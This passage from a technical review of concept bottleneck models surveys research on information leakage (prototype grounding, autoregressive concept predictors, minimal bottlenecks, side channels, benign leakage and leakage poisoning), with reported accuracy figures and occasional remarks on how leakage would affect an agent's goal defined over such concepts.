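The definition is relative to a person, because a doctor and a patient have different concepts. It also covers concepts that affect each other. Heating metal changes its colour, so a change in temperature should change the model's variables for both temperature and colour. If the model's own account of causes didn't link the two, its variables could still be aligned, but it would predict the wrong effects of heating. An agent plans by predicting effects, so one with this flaw could have a goal with the right meaning and pursue it badly.

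Marconato and colleagues designed the definition for communication between people and models, and it allows two things that would be risky in a goal. The second condition lets a variable fall as its concept rises, so a consistently reversed variable counts as aligned. They also say that alignment need not be perfect or hold everywhere. A model that sorts apples by ripeness needs to share our meaning of "red" but perhaps not of "blue", since no blue apples will come up. This is reasonable for a classifier, which has no influence on which apples arrive, but an agent influences what it encounters and could bring about cases that the designers had excluded as irrelevant.

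### Concepts made of pictures

Most photographs have no such knobs. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) describes a model designed so that people can inspect the concept predictor itself. The model cuts an image into parts, for example one per object, and compares each part with learned example pictures called prototypes. A table lists the concepts that belong to each prototype, and each image part takes on the concepts of the prototypes it most resembles. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", then "red" in this model means "looks like the first picture or the second".

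Two design choices keep each prototype's picture accurate. Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype with the closest real image part from the training set, so people see something recognisable. It also recomputes each prototype's numerical representation from that picture, so the prototype can't contain information that the picture lacks. The label predictor receives hard concepts.

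The new model lost little or no accuracy on the final task. On pairs of coloured digits, it got 99.7% of the sums right and an ordinary CBM got 99.6%. On birds the figures were 63.4% and 63.6%, and on faces 83.0% and 84.0%. Concept accuracy on faces fell more, to 78.5% from the ordinary CBM's 81.3%.

People can also repair the table. When Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model on digits with deliberately faulty concept labels, some prototypes acquired the wrong concepts, such as a picture of one digit with the label of another. Deleting the faulty prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Each of these repairs applies to every later image, whereas correcting a concept in an ordinary CBM affects only one image.

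A table with more prototypes makes the model more accurate but takes longer to check. The evidence that people can judge a table by eye consists of example rows. Digits and coloured shapes are easy to judge, but on birds the model treated the whole photograph as a single part, so "leg colour" means "looks like one of these whole birds". This leaves open the problem Margeloiu and colleagues found on the same dataset.

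A neural network still computes how closely an image part resembles a prototype. The pictures show a person what the network compares an image with, but not which features determine the similarity score. A part could score as similar to a picture of a white tail because of its outline or lighting. Searching for altered images that match the wrong prototype, as Raman and colleagues did with their drawings, would test this weakness directly.

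## Can leakage be prevented, and at what cost in accuracy?

Researchers have tried to stop leakage by passing on only yes-or-no answers, by penalising extra information in training, by turning away unfamiliar inputs and by restricting the label predictor. The cost in accuracy depends first on the concept set. Let c be the true concepts, ĉ the values the model passes on, and y the label. Then:

I(y; ĉ) ≤ I(y; c) + I(y; ĉ | c)

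The left side is the information about the label that reaches the label predictor. The right side is the information in the true concepts plus the leakage. In the clinic example, the grade contains 2 bits and the bone spur gives 1 of them, so a model whose only concept is the spur needs 1 bit of leakage to grade every knee correctly. Without leakage, it has to guess between two grades and will be right half the time at best.

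Adding the second finding completes the concept set and removes this loss of accuracy. But models with hard concepts have often been less accurate than models with soft ones even when the set was complete, so missing concepts can't be the only cause.

### Passing on only yes or no

Rounding a score removes the distances that leak information, but it also hides the concept predictor's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset where that uncertainty matters. Points with label A came from two overlapping clusters, one with the concept and one without, so no model could reliably predict the concept for them. Points with label B came from clusters that were easy to tell apart. The concept doesn't help predict the label, but uncertainty about the concept indicates A. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft scores and 51.9% with rounded ones.

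The remedy from Lockhart and colleagues uses dropout, which randomly switches off units in a network and normally runs only during training. They left it on after training, ran the concept predictor repeatedly on each point, rounded each output to yes or no, and passed on the share that were yes. This raised accuracy from 51.9% to 95.2%. On their earlier dataset of four clusters, where only leakage could produce a good result, accuracy stayed at 49.7%, compared with 83.7% when they averaged the scores without rounding.

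By the conditional measure, the votes do leak information in the dataset with overlapping clusters, although they have been described as leak-free. A split vote there reveals label A even to someone who knows the true concept. An agent trying to raise the share of "yes" votes would therefore prefer clear examples of the concept to doubtful ones, and its designers might or might not mind that preference.

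Havasi and colleagues traced another part of the lost accuracy to concept predictors treating each concept separately. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal that is equally likely to have fur or scales. A model that draws the two concepts independently will predict both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter, although the animal must have exactly one. A label predictor with soft scores can learn what two scores of 0.5 mean, but one trained on true yes-or-no values was never trained on either impossible combination.

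Their autoregressive concept predictor avoids this by answering the questions in order, taking earlier answers into account:

p(c₁, …, c_K | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_K | x, c₁, …, c_{K−1})

After predicting "fur", the model can give "scales" a probability near zero. It samples 200 complete sets of concept values this way, predicts the label from each set and averages the predictions. The label predictor learns only from true concept values, so it cannot learn to use extra information hidden in the probabilities.

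Havasi and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs with the complete set of 112 attributes. In the table, a photograph counts as correct on concepts only if the model gets every attribute right.

| Model | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
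| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model's accuracy on species was within a percentage point of the best soft model's. The joint model with λ = 0.01 was about as accurate, but it predicted every attribute correctly for only one photograph in a thousand.

The comparison between soft and hard models is not quite fair, because the hard models for the bird data had a more flexible label predictor and trained for at least 150 passes through the data, compared with 60 for the soft ones. On hospital records, where both kinds trained for 20 passes, the plain hard model and a soft independent model both had a concept accuracy of 38.7%. The autoregressive model still did better, with 41.0% on concepts and 48.5% on the final task, which was to predict a score from 0 to 15 used to warn of a patient's decline. The best soft model reached 48.0% on that task.

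The figures for birds also suggest how the autoregressive model gained its accuracy. It got all of a bird's attributes right almost exactly as often as it got the species right, so it probably tends to get a species' attributes right or wrong together. All birds of a species have the same attribute labels, which lets the model infer later attributes from earlier ones. This helps a classifier, but it also creates another way for a white chest to affect the "white tail" variable, so a remedy for leakage can encourage concepts to drift from their named meanings.

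Autoregressive models are also slow to train. On the bird dataset, each pass took 83 seconds instead of 53, and the model needed 200 passes instead of 60, so training took about five times as long. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* describes a later design by Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2024) that learns a joint distribution over the concepts and so avoids predicting them one after another.

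None of this supplies information that the concepts lack. For incomplete concept sets, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no variables, 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. The side channel let hard models match the accuracy of jointly trained soft ones. A small extra network can predict the unnamed variables from the named concepts alone, which lets a user switch the side channel off. The model then performs like a hard model that never had one.

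*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) treats side-channel models as a general way around the limit the chosen concepts place on accuracy. These models keep the extra information out of the named variables, but it still influences the answer, so Espinosa Zarlenga counts what passes through a side channel as leakage too.

### Penalising extra information

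Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the standard design has no bottleneck. Training requires each variable to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. Even a variable that encoded the whole image would meet the requirement.

Their alternative, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a predictor that works in the opposite direction, from the true concept to the variable. If the concept alone is enough to predict the variable, the variable has no room for anything else. Let zⱼ be the variable for concept cⱼ, and let z be all the variables together. Training maximises this sum over all examples:

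log q(y | z) + β Σⱼ log q(cⱼ | zⱼ) − γ Σⱼ D( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) )

- The first term rewards the model for giving the correct label a high probability.
- The second rewards it for making each concept predictable from its own variable, with weight β.
- The third is the new penalty, with weight γ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Here it compares the variable's distribution given the whole image with its distribution given only the concept.

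When the backward predictor is optimal, the average divergence for each variable equals I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), which is the measure of leakage that matters for an agent trying to raise the variable.

For yes-or-no concepts, the network computes a value for each variable and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The target value is +3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false, and the penalty for missing it by d is γ × d²/2.

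The noise makes it hard for a model to store a second fact in small differences between values, such as 0.99 and 0.98, which it could otherwise do even when λ is large. If a minimal model recorded a second yes-or-no fact by moving the "bone spur" value 0.1 above or below its target, the noise would let a reader recover the fact only 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A shift of 2 would raise this to 98%, but the penalty would be 400 times larger.

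With noise of this size, a shift of d can convey at most d²/2 nats of information (the natural-logarithm unit, which the training terms also use). The shift can therefore improve the label term by at most d²/2, while it adds a penalty of γ × d²/2. In theory, leakage cannot improve the overall training objective once γ reaches 1, although real training may not find the best solution.

Almudévar and colleagues trained several designs under one protocol, so their figures are comparable. One dataset has images of objects held by a robot arm, and the task is to name the object's shape. The concepts leave out the object's horizontal position, which the researchers class as relevant to the task, and its vertical position, which they class as irrelevant. The middle columns show how much of the uncertainty about each position the concept variables remove once the true concepts are known.

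| Model | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 11.3% | 100.0% |
| Standard CBM | 28.1% | 7.4% | 99.9% |
| Autoregressive, hard | 28.2% | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| Minimal, low γ | 10.7% | 0.0% | 92.7% |
| Minimal, medium γ | 6.7% | 0.0% | 46.0% |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% |

The named concepts carry little information about the shape, so models limited to them are right only about a quarter of the time. Nearly all of the standard CBM's success came from other information. The vertical position disappeared even at low γ, because storing it added a penalty without any benefit.

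The autoregressive model's scores contained as much extra information as the standard CBM's, yet the autoregressive model was far less accurate. The researchers measured the scores before rounding them to yes-or-no answers, and only those answers reach the label predictor. Hard concepts therefore keep the extra information out of the final decision but don't remove it from the scores. If designers defined an agent's goal over the unrounded scores, the goal would still include the extra information.

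The minimal model with low γ shows that the measurements can miss leakage. On another set of computer-generated scenes, the same setting reduced the information about the omitted factors from 18.1% to 2.5%, but task accuracy stayed at 100%, while models that used only the concepts reached about 30%. The low-γ model's variables must have been passing on the object's shape, which the measurement did not cover because shape was the label, not an omitted factor. In this case, accuracy well above what the true concepts allow is a clearer sign of leakage.

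The effect was smaller on photographs. On bird photographs, with about half of the attribute groups, a medium γ lowered the measured leakage from 3.8% to 2.8% and barely changed species accuracy, which went from 77.6% to 77.4%. A high γ lowered leakage to 2.4% and accuracy to 73.5%. The leakage figures varied by about a point, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. On everyday images in ten classes, even a high γ lowered leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is difficult on such varied data.

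In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues instead penalise I(x; ĉ), the total information the concept values hold about the image. This includes the information they are supposed to hold, so the other training terms have to preserve it. They added the penalty to six kinds of model and report less leakage and, in most cases, better accuracy.

On birds, the accuracy of a jointly trained soft model rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, while a score for extra information about other concepts fell from 4.69 to 2.01. On photographs of everyday objects, the accuracy of the same kind of model rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of an unrestricted network. Results on animals were mixed, and the autoregressive model lost up to 0.8 points.

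These gains are compatible with the limit on leak-free models, because real models seldom reach that limit. An unrestricted network scored 91.9% on the same birds, so the soft model had plenty of room to improve. A penalty can help a model by discouraging it from memorising its training images. The limit matters more when concepts are missing. After the researchers removed the half of the attributes that best predicted the species, the leakage score was 16.29 without the penalty and 13.26 with it.

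The reason the penalty worked is less clear. Galliamov and colleagues estimated that ordinary CBMs held less information about the image than the penalised versions did. They suggest that ordinary CBMs compress indiscriminately and lose useful features, while the penalised models keep what helps predict the label. This may be right, but the penalty still did not reliably reduce the quantity it was designed to reduce. Tests of six different penalty weights were inconclusive.

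### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

GlanceNets, the design that Marconato and colleagues proposed in 2022, refuse to classify inputs unlike their training data.

A GlanceNet converts an image into a set of variables, then rebuilds the image from them. Some of the variables have concept labels, and training encourages each of these to follow a single feature of the scene. The rest are unnamed and are used only to rebuild the image, not to predict its label. The model rejects an image if the rebuilt version is poor or if the image's variables are too far from those typical of every known class. Marconato and colleagues set the limits to accept 95% of the training images, so the model also rejects about one familiar image in twenty.

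*GlanceNets: Interpretable, Leak-proof Concept-based Models* repeated the odd-or-even experiment with models that had learned only 4s and 5s. Any image a model rejected got a random answer, so a model without leakage would be right 50% of the time. An ordinary CBM was right about 64% of the time. The GlanceNet rejected around 85% of the images and was right about 51% of the time, but with rejection switched off it was right about 65% of the time. The whole improvement therefore came from rejection, and separating the features did not reduce leakage.

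A second experiment used drawings of simple shapes. Position hardly varied in training, but the test label depended on it. The ordinary CBM predicted the label correctly about 90% of the time, and the GlanceNet without rejection about 99%. With rejection, the GlanceNet rejected almost every test image, and its leakage was negligible.

On familiar images, GlanceNets were about as accurate as ordinary CBMs in 14 of 15 comparisons, but they leave some images unanswered. Rejecting an image is reasonable when the alternative is a meaningless answer, but it can't help when the images are familiar and the concept set is incomplete, as in the example of the biopsy that shows whether a cancer has spread. In their later work on matching meanings, Marconato and colleagues point out two other weaknesses. GlanceNets align their variables with the factors that generated the data, which may differ from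 the concepts people use, and they need a moderate number of concept labels.

### Restricting the label predictor

Ragkousis and Parbhoo allow some leakage but confine it to places where a person can see it. They first train a decision tree on the true yes-or-no concepts. The tree sorts examples into groups using one concept at a time, and it stops when the concepts no longer help or a group would become too small. They then try to split each group further with a second tree, which uses the soft scores of the concepts that defined the group. The minimum group size stays the same, so any new split must use extra information in the scores. The leakage for that split, measured in bits, is the reduction in uncertainty about the label.

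In one example, the available attributes could not distinguish red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The second tree separated them according to whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was below 70%. A user can see that this step depends on a probability and can choose to stop at the first tree.

The first tree divided images of the digits 6, 8 and 9 into 15 groups, using concepts such as length and thickness. Scores from a sequentially trained concept predictor allowed further splits in three of these groups. In the group with the most leakage, 0.23 bits, accuracy rose from 45% to 58%. Scores from a jointly trained predictor allowed further splits in six groups. In that same high-leakage group, they leaked 0.97 bits and raised accuracy to 81%, which fits the earlier finding that joint training stores label information in the scores.

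Ragkousis and Parbhoo also tested bird identification with only 45 of the 112 attributes. The tree with hard concepts identified the species correctly 46.5% of the time, and adding the second trees raised this to 47.4%. A tree that could use soft scores from the start reached 55.6%, and an unrestricted network reached 84.4%. Confining the leakage therefore recovered only about a tenth of the difference in accuracy between the hard and soft trees.

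Part of the accuracy loss came from using trees, not from blocking leakage. With the same hard concepts, a neural label predictor reached 56.1% accuracy, almost ten points more than the tree. Giving the tree more attributes reduced total leakage, as one would expect from the limit, because there was less missing information for leakage to replace.

Sun and colleagues remove the learned label predictor. For each class, the language model GPT-4 lists five visible parts, such as a tail, and six descriptions of each part, such as a fan shape. A fixed table records which descriptions belong to which class. To classify an image, the model adds up the probabilities of each class's descriptions and picks the class with the highest total. Two classes with identical descriptions would always get the same total, so the model can't use a hidden code to tell them apart.

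This model reached 86.0% accuracy on bird images, compared with 86.4% for a classifier working directly on the underlying network's features and 83.8% for the best competing CBM. On everyday images in ten classes, it reached 89.2%, slightly above the direct classifier's 88.8%.

Sun and colleagues say that their design eliminates leakage, but their training method still allows it. For each training image, they mark only the descriptions listed for the correct class as present, and they also train the concept predictor on the label. If "fan-shaped tail" is listed only for goldfish, another kind of fish with the same tail is marked as not having one. The network can then learn to recognise goldfish by any means and raise the "fan-shaped tail" variable. The fixed table prevents the label predictor from learning a code, but the concept predictor can still encode the class in the variables.

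Their test for leakage does not settle this. They removed the most important concepts one after another, reasoning that a model with less leakage should lose accuracy faster, and their model lost accuracy fastest. However, any model that links each class to a short list of variables will lose accuracy quickly when those variables are removed, whether they detect a feature such as fan-shaped tails or the class itself, such as goldfish.

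### Using concepts to filter out gender

Named concepts might also serve as a filter, since a model that has to describe a photograph in terms of stoves and ladders before naming the activity should lose most of the information about who is in it. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, using 20,792 photographs of men and women in 200 activities. GPT-3 produced a list of 1,976 candidate concepts, most of them objects or places, and CLIP scored each photograph on them.

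The researchers measured bias amplification, which is how much more a model's predicted activities reveal about gender than the true activities do. To make the comparison fair, they first added random errors to the true activities until these were only as accurate as the model's predictions.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Network without concepts, with adversary | 42.83% | 7.21% |
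| CBM | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| CBM with top-k filter | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| CBM with top-k filter and adversary | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The bottleneck alone lowered bias amplification by only half a point and accuracy by 2.6 points. The top-k filter keeps only the highest concept scores for each photograph and sets the rest to zero, which removes many small values that could together carry hidden information. The adversary is a second network trained to infer gender from the model's output, while the model is trained to make this harder. Combining the filter and the adversary cut bias amplification by 28% compared with the network without concepts, and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Much of the improvement came from the adversary, which reduced bias more when added to the network without concepts than the bottleneck did alone.

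Tong and colleagues also tried removing concepts associated with gender. To find them, they trained the model to predict gender and looked at which concepts it relied on most. These included "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". When they deleted such concepts and retrained the model, bias amplification did not improve. They suspect that the retrained model used the same information from the remaining scores. When they instead set the concepts to zero in the finished model without retraining it, bias amplification fell by 0.3 to 0.5 points and accuracy by about 0.6.

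The small scores also affected the main task. For one photograph of frying, the strongest concepts were sensible, such as a stove and a kitchen. But 332 concepts contributed to the decision, and the weakest 307 together mattered about as much as the strongest eight. With only the top 25, the model changed its answer to "cooking".

Shortening the list for every photograph made the model much less accurate. Accuracy was about 12% when an average of 31 concepts contributed to each activity, and close to that of the network without concepts when the average was 804. The top-k filter was more accurate with a short list, reaching 37.5% with 30 concepts per photograph.

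Adding concepts raises accuracy because each new one can supply information that the others lack. The information that k concepts give about the label is a sum:

I(y; c₁, …, c_k) = I(y; c₁) + I(y; c₂ | c₁) + … + I(y; c_k | c₁, …, c_{k−1})

No term can be negative, so adding concepts to the list never lowers the limit on accuracy. But the same equation holds if y is replaced by gender, or by anything else the designers hoped to leave out. Adding concepts therefore never reduces how much the list reveals about gender, and usually increases it, even if every concept value is correct. Mahinpei and colleagues found, using random concepts, that the content of each concept hardly matters when there are enough of them.

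Soft scores add further leakage. If each variable leaked an independent 0.01 bits, ten variables would leak 0.1 bits and a thousand would leak 10 bits, enough to distinguish about a thousand possibilities. A limit that seems strict for one variable can therefore be loose for the whole layer. Because short concept lists reduce accuracy and long ones leak unwanted information, some researchers, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prefer designs that deliberately keep some leakage.

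## Is leakage always harmful?

At the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that useful models need some leakage, because real concept sets are usually incomplete, which limits the accuracy of leak-free models. He concluded that researchers should learn to control leakage instead of trying to remove it all.

Critics say that leakage makes corrections unreliable and models harder to interpret and less safe to use. In *Position*, his conference slides, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) doubts only the claims about corrections and interpretability.

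### Models that leak by design

His argument builds on two older designs. The simpler one, the hybrid model, adds unnamed units to the bottleneck, like the spare variable that Mahinpei and colleagues tried. Its label predictor uses both the named and unnamed values. The unnamed units form a side channel that is trained only to help predict the label, so it can make up for missing concepts.

Hybrid models are accurate, but in *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found that correcting the concepts in these models had little effect. On birds and faces, plain CBMs overtook the hybrids after several corrections. A likely reason is that the unnamed units can also encode information about, say, wing colour, so the label predictor depends little on the named variable.

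The design they proposed instead, the concept embedding model, computes two lists of numbers from the image for each concept. One list, v⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, v⁻, represents it as absent. The model also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on a mixture:

v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

Suppose the model gives "white wings" a probability of 0.1. The label predictor then receives 0.1v⁺ + 0.9v⁻. If a person sees that the wings are white and corrects the probability to 1, the label predictor receives only v⁺.

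v⁺ comes from the image, so it differs between white-winged birds and can carry information that no named concept covers. This information remains after a correction, which only switches from one list to the other, whereas a correction in a plain CBM overwrites the single number that could have held it. The lists for "white wings" were similar among birds of the same species, so they held information about species as well as wings.

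The researchers also introduced random interventions during training. Each time the model processes a training image, each concept's p has a 25% chance of being replaced with the true value, so the label predictor learns from both corrected and uncorrected inputs. This made corrections to concept embedding models much more effective, but it did not help hybrid models.

Concept embedding models were up to 45 percentage points more accurate than plain CBMs on an artificial task. On a face-classification task with 256 classes and only six concepts, they were about 5 points more accurate than a network without concepts. They were also more robust than plain CBMs to a few wrong corrections, perhaps because the list of numbers that a wrong correction selects still carries useful information about the label. That helps a user who occasionally makes mistakes. But if the answer stays right after someone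 enters a false value for a concept, the answer can't depend much on that concept.

### Two conditions for benign leakage

To separate acceptable leakage from the rest, Espinosa Zarlenga divides the model's representation of each concept into two parts. A correction changes the first part, c̄ᵢ, and leaves the second part, the residual rᵢ, as it was. In a hybrid model, c̄ᵢ is the named variable, and the unnamed units are a residual that all the concepts share. Let r stand for all the residuals together, ĉ for the full representations, and the subscript −i for every concept except i. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

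Sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

Localization: I(y; c̄ᵢ | rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the residual holds all the information about the label that is in the input but missing from the true concepts. Localization means that whatever concept i adds about the label is in the part that a correction changes.

In the clinic example, the grade depends on two findings, and the only named concept is the bone spur. If the residual records the second finding, both sides of the sufficiency formula equal 1 bit. If the residual also records whether there is a spur, the named variable adds no information beyond the residual, so the left side of the localization formula is 0 bits while the right side is still 1 bit. If a doctor then corrected the named variable, the residual would still contain the old reading of the spur, and the label predictor could still use it.

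Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage with an extra term in the training loss. For each training image, the model computes its residual as usual, but the true concepts replace the predicted ones. The label predictor still has to give the right label:

L_int = average of −log₂ p(y | c, r)

A weight, λ_int, scales this term relative to the usual penalties for wrong concepts and labels. The term needs only one more pass through the label predictor, and it lengthened a concept embedding model's training by about 10%.

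A short proof connects the loss to sufficiency. If the label predictor is flexible enough to give the best possible probabilities, its average penalty equals the uncertainty that remains once the true concepts and the residual are known:

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)

Training can't change H(y | c), which depends only on the data, so it can lower the penalty only by increasing I(y; r | c), the information that the residual adds. In the clinic, an empty residual leaves a penalty of 1 bit, and storing the second finding in the residual reduces the penalty to zero.

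Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes, but does not prove, that training will keep each concept's information in its own variable (localization). When the label predictor receives the true value for "bone spur", the simplest solution is to use it. Storing the same fact in the residual and learning to find it there is more complicated, and neural networks tend to settle on simpler solutions.

### Twenty-two concepts and 500 unnamed units

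The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a hybrid model with 500 unnamed units and the extra loss (λ_int = 5). He compared it with an independently trained CBM, which served as the leak-free model.

| Model | Species accuracy | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, with the extra loss | 73.3% | 0.937 |
| Leak-free CBM | 47.6% | 0.939 |

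The hybrid was far more accurate than the leak-free model on species and about equally accurate on concepts. Corrections also worked, and after several of them the hybrid was more accurate than the leak-free model was with all 22 concepts corrected.

He then checked whether the two models used the concepts in the same way. Both had linear label predictors, so he listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45, and the difference between these averages is not statistically significant. A hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the leak-free model.

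Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the leaky model is no less interpretable than a leak-free one by the measures researchers normally use, and that critics should specify which definition of interpretability it fails. He adds that when concepts are missing, a leak-free model can't fully explain the label either and is much less accurate.

The overlap in weights is weaker evidence than it may seem. Tong and colleagues found that many weak inputs can together matter as much as the strongest few. A weight's effect also depends on the number it multiplies. The named concepts range from 0 to 1, but the unnamed units aren't limited to that range. A unit with a value of 10 and a weight of 0.2 affects the answer twice as much as a concept with a value of 1 and a weight of 1.

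The unnamed units seem to have determined many of the answers, because the hybrid classified about 26 more photographs correctly in every hundred but predicted the concepts no better. In their 2025 work on noisy images, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that a network without any concepts reached 71.4% on a similarly reduced version of the bird task. The 500 unnamed units may therefore be enough to identify most of the birds with little help from the 22 concepts.

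Corrections can help even when a unit is a fairly poor detector of its concept. In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with no penalty for wrong concept predictions. He assigned 22 of its units to the concepts, and the extra loss replaced their values with the true ones. Correcting these units then improved the network's answers. Without correction, the units predicted their concepts with an AUC of about 0.81, well above chance but below the hybrid's 0.94. He treats this as a sign that the loss encourages localization. For an agent with a goal over one of these units, however, the relevant value is the one the unit computes, not the true value a person would enter.

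### Correcting some of the concepts

The extra loss trains the label predictor for the case where a person corrects every concept, but real users correct far fewer. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, tested what happens when a person corrects only some of the concepts.

They prove that the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. Even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, a correction can increase the error by an arbitrarily large amount.

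An invented case shows one way this can happen. Suppose the label has nothing to do with wing colour, and the residual stores everything the label depends on, plus a copy of the model's guess about wing colour. Both conditions hold. During ordinary training the named variable and the copy always agree, so the label predictor is never trained on a mismatch. A correction creates one, and the predicted label could then be anything. The extra loss trains the label predictor on mismatches, but only those that arise when every concept has its true value. With 50 concepts, that is one of about 10¹⁵ possible sets of corrections.

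In their test on birds, Verghese and colleagues made 80 sets of 50 attributes, trained hybrid models on each, and then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. The table shows how the average task loss, which measures error in predicting the species, changed from its level before any corrections.

| Training | Change after all corrections | Largest increase along the way | Orders with an increase at some stage |
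|---|---|---|---|
| Extra loss | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| Extra loss and step-by-step penalty | not listed here | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

Without the extra loss, correcting every concept raised the task loss by 0.0198. The extra loss removed that harm, but in nine out of ten correction orders the model still did worse at some stage than with no corrections. The step-by-step penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept makes the prediction worse, made such stages less common and the increases in task loss much smaller. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

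Corrections did harm more often when the concept set left out more information about the species. They are therefore least reliable when the concept set is incomplete, which is the situation that is supposed to justify leakage. The extra loss also raised the mean squared error of the concept predictions from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding the step-by-step penalty lowered it to 0.146.

### Leakage poisoning

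Corrections can also fail when the input differs from the training data, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning. They tested speckled images, with specks affecting at most 10% of each image. The table compares two models that use all 112 bird attributes. Both are concept models converted from already trained networks, but only one has a side channel.

| Model | Clean, uncorrected | Noisy, uncorrected | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, all corrected |
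|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side channel | 69.0% | 3.8% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| Side channel | 71.8% | 4.3% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

The noise made both models almost useless until someone corrected their concepts. With every concept corrected, the side channel raised the score by 4.6 points on clean images and lowered it by 33.5 points on noisy ones. Results on the noisy images varied by roughly 7 to 10 points between training runs, much less than the 33.5-point drop.

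With such a side channel, a radiologist could enter all ten x-ray findings correctly and still get a wrong grade from the model.

The researchers' remedy, MixCEM, stores two fixed lists of numbers for each concept and adds a residual that depends on the image. It multiplies the residual by 1 − H(p), where p is the predicted probability that the concept is present and H(p) is the uncertainty of that prediction in bits. The residual disappears when p is 0.5, and about 71% of it remains when p is 0.95. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on noisy images, so less of the damaged information reaches the label predictor. Training also drops residuals at random so the label predictor learns to work without them.

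On clean images, MixCEM's accuracy was within about 2 points of the best concept model's. On noisy images of animals, with only a tenth of the concepts available, its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than a concept embedding model's. MixCEM did not always regain its accuracy on clean images, and it can still fail if the images are so damaged that an expert can't recognise the concepts.

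This protection depends on the model being uncertain when an image is unfamiliar. If the concept predictions are confident, most of the residual gets through. Raman and colleagues found that in other concept models, changing irrelevant pixels could move a concept's prediction most of the way from 0 to 1, so a confident prediction doesn't mean the image is like the training data.

### When decisions must depend only on the concepts

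Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage poisoning a legitimate concern, along with a related worry about shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. He sets shortcuts aside because any neural network can learn them. That is a good reason not to blame them on concept models, but it is less helpful to designers who chose a bottleneck to exclude shortcuts, since 500 unnamed units give them another way to reach the output.

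Whether leakage is acceptable depends on what the model is for. A radiologist wants accurate grades that improve when someone corrects a finding. If an x-ray shows a sign of disease that the ten findings miss, it is better for the model to use that sign. Benign leakage is acceptable for this use, provided the designers test the model on partial corrections and damaged images.

Other decisions must be based only on the named quantities. Suppose a lender may use only income and repayment history to decide on loans. A more accurate model that also used the applicant's postcode would break the rule, even if every correction to income improved its predictions. Requiring sufficiency makes this worse, because the residual must then hold everything else that helps predict the label, including the postcode.

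The same restriction applies to a goal meant to refer only to diamonds. If designers define the goal as the output of a hybrid model, it includes whatever the residual contains. They could instead define the goal over the named part, c̄ᵢ, and let the agent use the residual only for predicting and planning. Localization seems to support this, since it puts the concept's information about the label in c̄ᵢ.

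But neither condition limits what else c̄ᵢ contains. If c̄ᵢ were slightly higher for bright images, and brightness had nothing to do with the label, the leakage would still count as benign. Ruling this out would require I(x; c̄ᵢ | cᵢ) to be zero. The extra loss doesn't push this mutual information towards zero, because the label predictor receives the true value instead of c̄ᵢ when that loss is computed.

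## What happens when a language model is given a concept bottleneck?

A language model writes text by predicting tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To do this through a bottleneck, it would need a set of concepts covering everything in the preceding text that affects the next token. This task is much harder than grading knees on a four-step scale. Steerling-8B, the largest model in this section, has a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens.

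A language model might have to finish the sentence "The capital of France is" using concepts that specify only that the next word is a European capital. If fifty capitals are equally likely, about 5.6 bits of uncertainty remain (log₂ 50). A concept for France would remove that uncertainty, but the next sentence may depend on a surname from an earlier page, a plural ending or the third digit of a sum. Designers have therefore either limited their models to sorting texts into a few classes or let information outside the named concepts reach the output as well.

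### Sorting texts into classes

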